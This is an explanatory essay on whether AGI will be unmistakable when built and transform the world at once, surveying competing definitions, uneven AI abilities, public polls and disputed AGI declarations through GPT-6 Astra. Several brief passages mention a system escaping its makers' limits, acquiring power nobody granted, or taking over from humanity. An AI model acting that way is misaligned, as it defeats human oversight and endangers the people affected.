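# Will AGI be obvious when it is built, and will it change the world at once?

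## What is the expectation, and where does it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. People disagree about which tasks and which people. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, describes it as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and many other definitions are variations on that. The writer Jasmine Sun observed in *agi (disambiguation)* (2025) that the leading AI companies have all more or less adopted AGI as their goal, with surprisingly little agreement on what the word means.

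In May 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, published an essay called *AGI is not a milestone*. They argued against the intuition, which they attributed to many people, that AGI will be so powerful and so humanlike that its arrival will be obvious, and that it will immediately bring massive benefits and risks. These included the automation of a large part of the economy, much faster innovation (in AI research too), and possibly a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at any task. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that no level of ability has special significance, that AGI will have no immediate impact, and that even a slow transformation of the economy is uncertain.

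The intuition bundles together four claims:

- AGI will be humanlike, with roughly a person's way of behaving and a person's spread of abilities.
- Its arrival will be unmistakable, so that informed people agree it exists about as soon as someone builds it.
- Large benefits will follow at once.
- Large dangers will follow at once.

"At once" here means within months or a few years. A much longer period would differ little from the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the economic effects to take decades.

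None of these four claims implies the others. A system with a very different mix of abilities from a human's could still upend the labour market within a year. A very humanlike system could exist for months without the public knowing if its makers kept it secret. Dangers could come early and benefits late, or the reverse. So a good argument against one claim does not refute the other three.

### From Turing's game to OpenAI's charter

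Humanlikeness is the oldest part of the expectation. Sun traces the idea of a general-purpose thinking machine to 1947, when the British mathematician Alan Turing imagined machines that could do any job of a "human computer" (then a person who calculated for a living) ten thousand times faster. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. He guessed that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes of questions.

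Turing's game already contains two parts of the expectation. The standard is human conversation, and an ordinary observer can apply it by talking to the machine, without any theory of intelligence. But even Turing stated the result as a percentage, for a chosen kind of judge and a chosen number of minutes. Giving the judge five hours, or picking judges who know how such machines fail, would change the date of success, so the game doesn't define a single moment of arrival.

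The expectation of sudden change comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. His 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In this account, the immense benefit and the immense danger both depend on building the first such machine. Good called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

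But Good's threshold is far above AGI. A machine that equals a typical person at most tasks may be no better than today's engineers at designing machines. Good's conclusion follows from AGI only with an extra premise, such as that thousands of fast copies of a merely competent researcher would be enough to start the process.

Films then gave the event a date. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), George Musser recalls that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, went into operation on January 12, 1992, and that Skynet, the machine intelligence of the early *Terminator* films, became "a new order of intelligence" on August 29, 1997.

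The term "AGI" came later than all of this, and its original purpose was more modest. Sun credits it to the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, around 2002 (the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but it didn't catch on). Goertzel wanted a title for a book and a name for a small research community that would set its work apart from "narrow" AI, systems that each do a single task. The best-known narrow system of the day was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, researchers used the new name to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI then, heard it as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing serious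 work and those wasting their time.

Goertzel's loose definition required some self-understanding, some autonomous self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that nobody had foreseen when building the system. It included no economic criteria. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser, and the early AGI researchers expected machines to pass it and keep going.

Since then, the term has come to suggest something more advanced. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people who now use it mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. This shift probably explains much of the expectation. It is much easier to believe that a superintelligence would transform the world in a year than that a system with a typical office worker's abilities would, and using the same term for both can make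 the second claim seem more plausible.

OpenAI brought the economy into the definition of AGI with its 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that definition, AGI would almost necessarily have a large economic effect, though not necessarily a sudden one. OpenAI also treated AGI as an event to plan around. It promised to stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. That promise only works if people can tell when AGI is near. By 2024 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had backed away from this view. In an interview that Scientific American quotes, he said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and doubted that two people would agree even on the year it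 arrived.

### Why the atomic bomb was a milestone

A milestone is an event that people can recognise when it happens and that calls for a change of plan. Narayanan and Kapoor's model is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. They argue that two properties made the bomb a milestone, observability and immediate impact. Everyone who watched the test explosion in New Mexico on July 16, 1945 could tell that the bomb worked. Within a month the United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki and Japan had announced its surrender. Historians still argue over how much the bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed to the surrender, but the comparison holds either way, because the bomb gave generals and governments reason to change their plans straight away.

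The atomic bomb depended on a physical threshold. A chain reaction dies out in a small enough lump of plutonium, but grows once the lump exceeds a critical mass. The bomb's effect also didn't depend on the cooperation of the people it was dropped on.

Even the bomb was less observable than the comparison suggests. After the July test, the army told the press that an ammunition store had blown up, and for three weeks almost nobody outside the project knew otherwise. AGI could likewise be obvious to its builders and hidden from everyone else, because companies use models internally before they release them. Sun expects people to dispute any claim to AGI more fiercely if outsiders can't examine the model.

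A deeper reason to doubt that AGI will be observable is that AI abilities don't arrive together. AI systems exceed experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, an unevenness researchers call jaggedness. An early version of this point, Moravec's paradox, dates from 1988. Scientific American illustrates it with machines that perform complex mathematics while most robots struggle to fold laundry or turn a doorknob. If a system passes the human level on one task this year and on another in five years, the date of AGI depends on how much weight the observer gives each task. People with different jobs will weigh the tasks differently, and no measurement of the system can settle who is right.

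AGI may also fail to change the world at once because inventions take time to become useful products and spread. Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that people often conflate when they talk about "AI progress". Invention is the development of a new method or model, innovation is turning it into something useful, and diffusion is its spread into everyday use by firms, institutions and people. For example, a laboratory's invention might be a model that translates contracts without error. Innovation happens when a software company builds a product around the model that tracks defined terms and flags doubtful clauses for a lawyer. Diffusion happens when law firms buy the product and retrain their staff, insurers agree to cover the work, and courts accept the result. Unlike the immediate effect of a bomb, the model's effect depends on thousands of decisions by other people. Narayanan and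 Kapoor point out that this process took decades for electricity and computing.

The comparison with the bomb can also mislead. The bomb is an example of a milestone, but it isn't evidence that AI will neither be obvious when it is built nor change the world at once. Software costs little to copy, and a company can put a new model in front of millions of existing users in a day, which nobody could do with a dynamo. A sufficiently capable system might also do some of the product-building and retraining itself.

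### Capability is not power, and vague is not unimportant

The argument over danger depends on a different distinction, between capability and power. Narayanan and Kapoor use "capability" for what a system can do when someone sets it a task, and "power" for what its surroundings allow it to change. For example, a model that can fill in a bank transfer correctly might draft the transfer for a clerk to approve in one office, and hold the account password and send the money itself in another. Its capability is the same in both offices, but it has much more power in the second because someone gave it more access. Narayanan and Kapoor think that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, blurs this distinction by describing "powerful AI" both as able to prove unsolved theorems (a capability) and as ordering materials and directing experiments (powers that people would have to grant).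 The definitions don't settle the hard question of whether a capable enough system could acquire power that nobody granted it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AGI unobservable because there is "no clear capability threshold that has particular significance". This combines two independent claims, that the threshold is not clear and that it is not significant. Dusk becomes night at no exact minute, yet a driver who ignores the change will hit something. A car's odometer reaches 100,000 kilometres at an exact moment, but nothing about the car changes. If AGI is like dusk, its arrival will not be unmistakable, but large benefits or dangers could still follow quickly once a system is well past the unclear boundary. Showing that nobody can define AGI precisely therefore counts against the claim that it will be recognised on arrival, but hardly at all against the claim that its effects will be rapid,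 which needs a separate refutation.

### How many people believe it?

Nobody seems to have measured how many people hold this expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "many people" share the intuition but cited no survey, and existing polls cover related questions.

The closest evidence comes from the Sentience Institute, an American research group. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports a survey of 1,099 US adults, conducted between May and July 2023, that asked when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would emerge. The survey left all three terms undefined to capture what people already meant by them. Most respondents expected advanced AI within a few years. According to the news site BroBible, citing a report in *New Scientist*, 30% of people in the institute's surveys thought AGI already existed. BroBible described AGI as AI that can do any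 task a human can, but the researchers had not given respondents that definition. The 30% figure is second-hand and deserves little weight. If it is roughly right, though, it fits the expectation badly, because a large minority thought AGI had arrived when most people did not and daily life looked much as it had the year before. The people who thought AGI existed either had an undemanding notion of it or did not expect its arrival to change everything.

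More recent polls are better sourced but measure the expectation less directly. Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults in February what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while robots and science fiction, including the HAL and Skynet films, made up 8%. Film androids are therefore not what most people think of first, although chatbots are humanlike in conversation, the ability Turing chose to test. In a 2026 YouGov poll, the share of Americans who said AI is better than humans at thinking was only 4 points higher than the share who said it is worse, which suggests that the public has no settled view on whether machines have caught up.

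CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI and worried about jobs. In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of respondents concerned about a potential threat to human survival. These are strong feelings about AI in general, but a person can hold them without expecting a distinct moment when AGI appears. They might expect the harm to build up over forty years, or to come from people misusing ordinary systems. The claim that the expectation is popular may be correct, but it remains an assertion.

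### What each claim would require

For AGI to be humanlike, its abilities would have to improve more or less together, so that a system able to pass a profession's exams could also do the dull, varied tasks that members of the profession do all day. People would have to be able to predict its strengths and weaknesses from their experience of other people, but it would not need a brain like ours.

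AGI's arrival could be obvious for either of two reasons. A new system might be so much more capable than earlier ones that it met nearly every reasonable definition at once, or its effects might be so visible that nobody cared about definitions any more. Outsiders would also need enough access to the system to check. People would have to recognise AGI in time to act on it, so agreement reached ten years later wouldn't count.

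The expectation of rapid benefits depends on the strongest assumptions. The new systems would have to be useful with little new product design, retraining or legal change, or be able to supply most of that themselves. Steps that stay slow regardless, such as following patients through a drug trial or building a power station, would also have to matter little to the total benefit.

AGI may not have to be widely adopted to become dangerous quickly. An economy-wide benefit requires millions of people to take up a technology, but a disaster might require only one malicious user, one company that hands a system too much power, or one system that escapes its makers' limits. Rapid danger still requires a harmful ability that earlier systems lacked, a way for that ability to give power over something that matters, and defences that haven't caught up by the time a person or an AI system uses it.

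## Would the different definitions of AGI be met at the same time?

More than twenty definitions of AGI are in use. Narayanan and Kapoor sort them into those about a system's impact on the world, its internal workings, and its behaviour in tests, and they find a flaw in each kind. The flaws would hardly matter if one system met all the definitions within a few months, because people could then agree that AGI had arrived without agreeing on what the term means. Whether that will happen depends mostly on how evenly AI abilities improve.

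### Impact, internals and behaviour

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its impact, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* describes a similar "employment test" from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such AI would matter a great deal, but they object that this kind of definition describes the state of the world as much as the system. For example, whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. If they never do, it can't do the job, however capable it is. A laboratory test therefore can't show whether a system meets the definition. That becomes clear only as firms put the system to work, which may take decades.

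Impact definitions could be applied earlier by asking what a system could do if people let it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can simulate real workplaces well enough to find out. This is a good objection to laboratory tests but a weaker one to trials in real workplaces. If a hospital, an insurer and a shipping company each gave a system a hundred real jobs for six months, the results would show a good deal about what it could do in the rest of the economy, long before it was adopted there. It would still be late by the time anyone could tell whether a system met an impact definition, though probably not as late as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

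Some definitions of AGI depend on a system's internal workings, such as whether it really understands cause and effect, or reasons and plans as people do. Researchers can't easily observe these, so they test behaviour instead, most famously with the Turing test. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, engineers have built systems that pass each such test without the humanlike internal workings it was supposed to detect.

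The remaining group of definitions, by far the most common, depends only on how a system performs in tests. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, defines parity between human and machine intelligence by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Anyone can check the result, but developers can raise a system's score without making it more useful at work.

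### DeepMind's levels

The more careful behavioural definitions are meant to cover so many abilities that a system couldn't meet them just by being good at exams. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). They compare it only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English prose with that of fluent, literate English speakers.

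In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated AI systems by comparing their performance with people's. An "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, an "exceptional" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Narrow and general systems are rated separately. Among narrow systems, Deep Blue was rated exceptional and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, superhuman. ChatGPT was rated an "emerging AGI" because it was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks.

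"Levels of AGI" treats "competent AGI" as the best match for many older definitions. This level requires a system to equal the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper places the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at "exceptional". It places the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI, one level below "competent", at "emerging". These definitions would be met at about the same time only if AI moved through most of the scale very quickly.

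The scheme can't yet be used as a test, because Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks and hesitate to fix the share that a system must pass. They guess that the share will be very high but below 100%. A system that equals the median skilled adult on 80% of tasks would count as a competent AGI if the rule were "most tasks" but not if it were 90%.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does give numbers. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency in cognitive tasks. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying how people's scores on many tests vary together.

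The method has four steps:

1. Divide intelligence into ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points.
2. Divide each broad ability into narrower ones and share out its points.
3. Give the AI system tasks like those that psychologists give people, and mark the results by hand.
4. Add up the points. A total of 100% counts as AGI.

"On-the-spot reasoning", for instance, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. In one adaptation task, the system has to sort cards by a rule it can learn only by being told whether each attempt was right. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 7 out of 10. It missed 2 of the 4 induction points and the adaptation point.

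| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

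Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, which means neither could keep what it learned from recent experience. In a typical task, the tester asks the system about the plot of a film they showed it the previous weekend.

Nobody seems to have published a full score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses frontier-model figures from the 2025 table. The 57% score is a year old, so it probably understates what the best systems can do now.

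The total also depends on how the scores are weighted and combined. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and that this amnesia would severely limit it. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to using a simple average. GPT-5's average across the ten abilities is 57% and its median is 50%, but its geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

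Whether a definition counts physical skill matters even more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half of its generality score to sensing and moving. A system without a body that had perfect marks for reasoning and language would get 50% on that measure. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out bodily skills, so the same system could get 100% on their measure.

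These disputes shrink near the top of Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, where a high total guarantees some breadth. A system can't score 95% without at least half marks for every ability. Adam Khoja, a co-author, gave a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("AGI is coming in 2028").

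### Profiles instead of totals

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published another proposal that avoids adding scores up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give the AI system a wide range of unpublished tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and plot where the system falls among those people on each faculty.

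Burnell and colleagues present such plots only for hypothetical systems. They think existing tests leave large gaps, especially in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody can yet draw a full profile of a real system.

One of the hypothetical systems beats the human median on all ten faculties. This is a harder standard than matching an average person, because most people are surely below the median at something. If the faculties varied independently, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. The real share is higher, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

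The comparison group can also change the result. A system that outperforms only 30% of professional Portuguese translators would fall short of "competent" on Morris and colleagues' scale. Among adults in general, most of whom know no Portuguese, it would rank near the top.

Whether an AI meets a definition also depends on what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, but they admit that the result depends on the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a future model that is superhuman at chess because it downloads a chess program. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Their main example is feeding a model a huge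 amount of text at once to make up for its inability to remember.

A system that can't remember a project may instead reread the whole file every morning, and an employer may not care as long as the work gets done. Such a system can meet a definition of AGI based on impact while failing one based on mental abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this workaround to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, employers would notice the missing memory too.

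### Why jaggedness separates the definitions

The uneven row of scores for GPT-5 is an example of jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the unevenness as local and opaque, meaning that a system can fail at a task that looks almost the same as one it has just done well, and users struggle to tell in advance which tasks it will fail. The paper cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI greatly improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar.

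Human abilities tend to go together, so psychologists can predict a good deal from a few tests. When a person passes a law exam, an employer can reasonably assume that she can also keep a diary and notice when she has misread a question. AGI may not be humanlike in this way. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI systems lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as the metacognition that lets people catch and correct their own errors, and that human intuitions about how AI will do on a new task are therefore badly wrong.

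The evidence so far is thin, but it suggests that AI systems remain uneven in their abilities as they improve. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several AI systems. In this sample, the better systems, led by two of Google's Gemini 3 models, were better across the board, but the profiles had broadly the same shape for all the systems. Knowledge of facts, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and keeping track of objects that are out of sight were among the weakest.

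The latest models are still uneven in practical work. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, scored 100% on a test of building software exploits, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. These scores aren't strictly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty. Scores also depend on the harness, the software used to run the model on a test. Astra got 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

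If all abilities rose in step, every definition would be a mark on one ruler, and fast progress would pass the marks in quick succession. With uneven abilities, most definitions have to wait for the slowest ability that they require. Let *t*(*a*) be the date on which ability *a* becomes good enough. A definition *D* that requires several abilities is then satisfied on the date

*T*(*D*) = the latest *t*(*a*) among the abilities that *D* requires.

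Two definitions of AGI that require the same nine abilities can still be met years apart if one also requires a tenth that AI develops much later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the related point that general-purpose AI is difficult to assess with a single metric because its abilities vary across tasks.

### One system and five definitions

Imagine a system that is superhuman at mathematics and programming and about as good at office work as the median office worker. It can discuss almost any topic in many languages. It can follow examples a user gives it during a task, but it retains nothing afterwards, so it can't learn on the job. It can't drive a car or control a robot.

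| Definition | What it requires | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | A wide range of topics, tasks and languages, and learning from a few examples | Yes |
| "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues | The level of the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Disputed. Its work is good enough, but it forgets each new skill |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten mental abilities | No. Without long-term memory it can't exceed 90% |
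| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and better performance than people at most economically valuable work | No. It only equals people at office work and can't do physical jobs |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies | Flexibility and reliability comparable to a person's, with five tests that include cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | No. It could write the bug-free program and formalise the proofs that he asks for, but it couldn't cook |

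There has already been disagreement over whether a real system, GPT-6 Astra, counts as AGI. Analysts at the research firm Forrester called it an early form of competent AGI while acknowledging that its learning lasted only for a session, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. The AGI Society, however, found the published evidence insufficient.

Suppose engineers then give the imaginary system a lasting memory. It becomes a competent AGI on almost any reading, and if it has no other gaps in its mental abilities, it also scores 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. It still doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people, because it only equals the median office worker. Nor does it meet Marcus's definition, because it still can't cook. The robotics needed for that might take another year or another fifteen.

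Several definitions could still be met at once if AI systems lack the same last ability for each of them. Learning on the job is the obvious candidate. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan's definition requires a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person, and the AI researcher François Chollet's is about acquiring new skills efficiently. ZDNet Korea reports that Hendrycks's group saw long-term memory as the only gap that needed a research breakthrough, and expected ordinary research and engineering to close the others. If they are right, several of the definitions based on mental ability could be met at around the same time. The definitions that require physical work would probably be met later, and those that require a changed economy would also have to wait for AI to spread through the economy.

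### Two views from inside the cloud

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The differences between them didn't matter while AI was far from all of them. The term was a useful way to refer to something beyond the narrow systems of the early 2000s, and it seemed possible that AI would progress smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, meeting all the definitions at roughly the same time. Instead, progress has been jagged, with AI much better at some tasks than others. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so people imagine completely different things when they hear the term. Toner wants people to drop it and name the specific change they have in mind. She would keep "superintelligence", which is just as fuzzy, because AI is still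 far enough from it for the term to be useful.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses a similar picture to defend the term. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, he compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers climbing the mountain notice a faint haze that thickens gradually, so they can't name the minute at which they enter the cloud. Later the air clears until everyone agrees that they are above it. Knowing about the cloud was still useful, because they roped themselves together before going in and brought cameras for the view from the top. Ord thinks that it is "already getting a bit misty", though he would set the bar for AGI a little higher than current systems.

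Toner and Ord disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both think the concept of AGI was useful when AGI was far off and becomes much less useful as it gets closer. For his own planning, Ord instead uses the point at which AI brings civilisational change. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These thresholds could also be met at different times, since a system might be able to seize power while most people still had jobs.

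Ord's analogy also makes the problem look simpler than it is. His hikers all measure visibility, and they disagree only about how thick the mist must be to count as a cloud. People who disagree about AGI often disagree about what to measure. One may be asking whether a system can hold a conversation and another whether it can work in a kitchen, without either being confused about the facts. Ord recognizes this. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from August 2026, his list of mistakes includes "assuming capabilities arrive together" and forecasting very different things in the same words.

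### What follows from a vague boundary

A vague boundary can separate two very different things. Philosophers illustrate this with baldness. Losing a single hair never turns a hairy man into a bald one, yet anyone can tell the two apart. Likewise, a system that drafts emails is very different from one that can do every office job, even if many small upgrades connect them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI has no clear threshold, and also that a system's effects depend on what people build around it and how they use it. The second argument would apply even if AGI had a precise definition, so it needs its own evidence about how technologies spread.

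The vagueness of the term "AGI" counts against the claim that AGI will be unmistakable, but how much depends on how quickly AI goes from meeting the first disputed definition to meeting the last. If that took three months, few people would remember the dispute. It has already taken longer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, and three years later AI still falls short of the more demanding definitions.

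Vagueness also causes trouble for any promise or contract that takes effect when AGI arrives, unless the parties set their own threshold. According to Sun, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI in a contract as AI systems that can generate $100 billion in profit. A precise figure like that settles when the contract applies, just as a legal alcohol limit settles who may drive, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

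A specific ability can also matter whether or not the system counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several strategically important kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI, including AI that can design and carry out a sophisticated cyber campaign against critical infrastructure. Such a system wouldn't need musical judgement or rhythm, which are both part of their AGI score.

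## Have people agreed when AGI was declared?

Since 2023 people have repeatedly announced AGI, or something close to it, and each time other well-informed people have looked at the same system and disagreed. Arguments about definitions have not faded so far. If people will know AGI when they see it, those arguments should fade once a good enough system is available to try.

Someone who expects AGI to be obvious can answer that these declarations were false alarms, which don't show that real AGI would be hard to notice. This is a fair reply from anyone who thinks AGI is still to come, though they have to explain why so many informed people were fooled. People who think AGI already exists can't give this reply, because they believe it arrived and others missed it.

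### From "sparks" to *Nature*

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper about OpenAI's GPT-4. They had tried an unreleased version on tasks ranging from mathematics and law to writing code that draws a unicorn, and they concluded that it could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete AGI. Critics including Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the training data, so outsiders couldn't tell which tasks were new to the model.

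Two years later a machine passed Turing's test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine and then say which was the human. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, according to an extract in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. They were right only 27% of the time, far below the 70% that Turing had predicted. GPT-4.5 had been instructed to play a particular kind of person, and judges chose it much less often without that instruction.

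The Turing test was the one test of machine intelligence that the general public had heard of, but the result changed very little. Within weeks people were arguing about AGI again on other grounds. In September 2026, the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* remarked in passing that AI had obviously learned to talk like a human long ago, and he thought AGI had more to do with whether a system keeps learning.

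The next argument was about o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he thought it was AGI. He invited readers to ask it many questions and consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, preferred the term "jagged AGI". He had given o3 an altered version of an old riddle whose answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and o3 gave that answer even though it no longer fit the wording. Both men were impressed by o3 and differed mainly over how much such failures should count.

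More claims about AGI came in December 2025, but the people making them didn't agree on who, if anyone, had built it. Integral AI, a Tokyo startup, announced that it had built the world's first AGI-capable model (Shimabukuro, 2025). Sam Altman suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. SmarterX, a marketing consultancy, reported that some AI watchers were calling Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and its coding tool the closest thing yet to AGI.

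In February 2026, about two weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the Alignment Forum post *AGI is here* declared that AGI had arrived. It used the standard its author would have set in 2018, which included novel reasoning, making plans and achieving goals.

A more academic argument appeared in *Nature* the same month. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answered yes. They judge AI as people judge each other, by accumulated evidence rather than one decisive test. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think that the best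 language models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third should not be required because hardly any humans reach it.

One reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A system that can do many clever things in many fields has general intelligence in an ordinary sense, but most people who hear that AGI has arrived will also expect it to be able to take over most jobs. Another possible objection is to judging intelligence by behaviour. Behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in people partly because people are built alike, but an AI system might produce the same answers in a very different way.

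### What was said about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch briefing that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. That spring he had still spoken of AGI as something in the future, saying in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that language models were "going to go to AGI".

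*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Brockman also said AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had originally predicted. He told Stratechery that people at OpenAI had at first imagined a point that everyone would agree was AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". This is stronger evidence against an unmistakable arrival than the same statement from a sceptic would be, because Brockman thinks AGI is here and had expected everyone to notice.

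His colleagues didn't join in. OpenAI's official account avoided the term and listed benchmark results, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). In a podcast interview around the same time, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He had already told Bloomberg in January 2025 that the term had become "very sloppy", PYMNTS reported.

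Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived, but he didn't define it. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, judging by Fridman's unusual test of whether an AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). On an earnings call shortly before his post about Astra, Huang had dismissed AGI as a senseless milestone, according to TechSpot.

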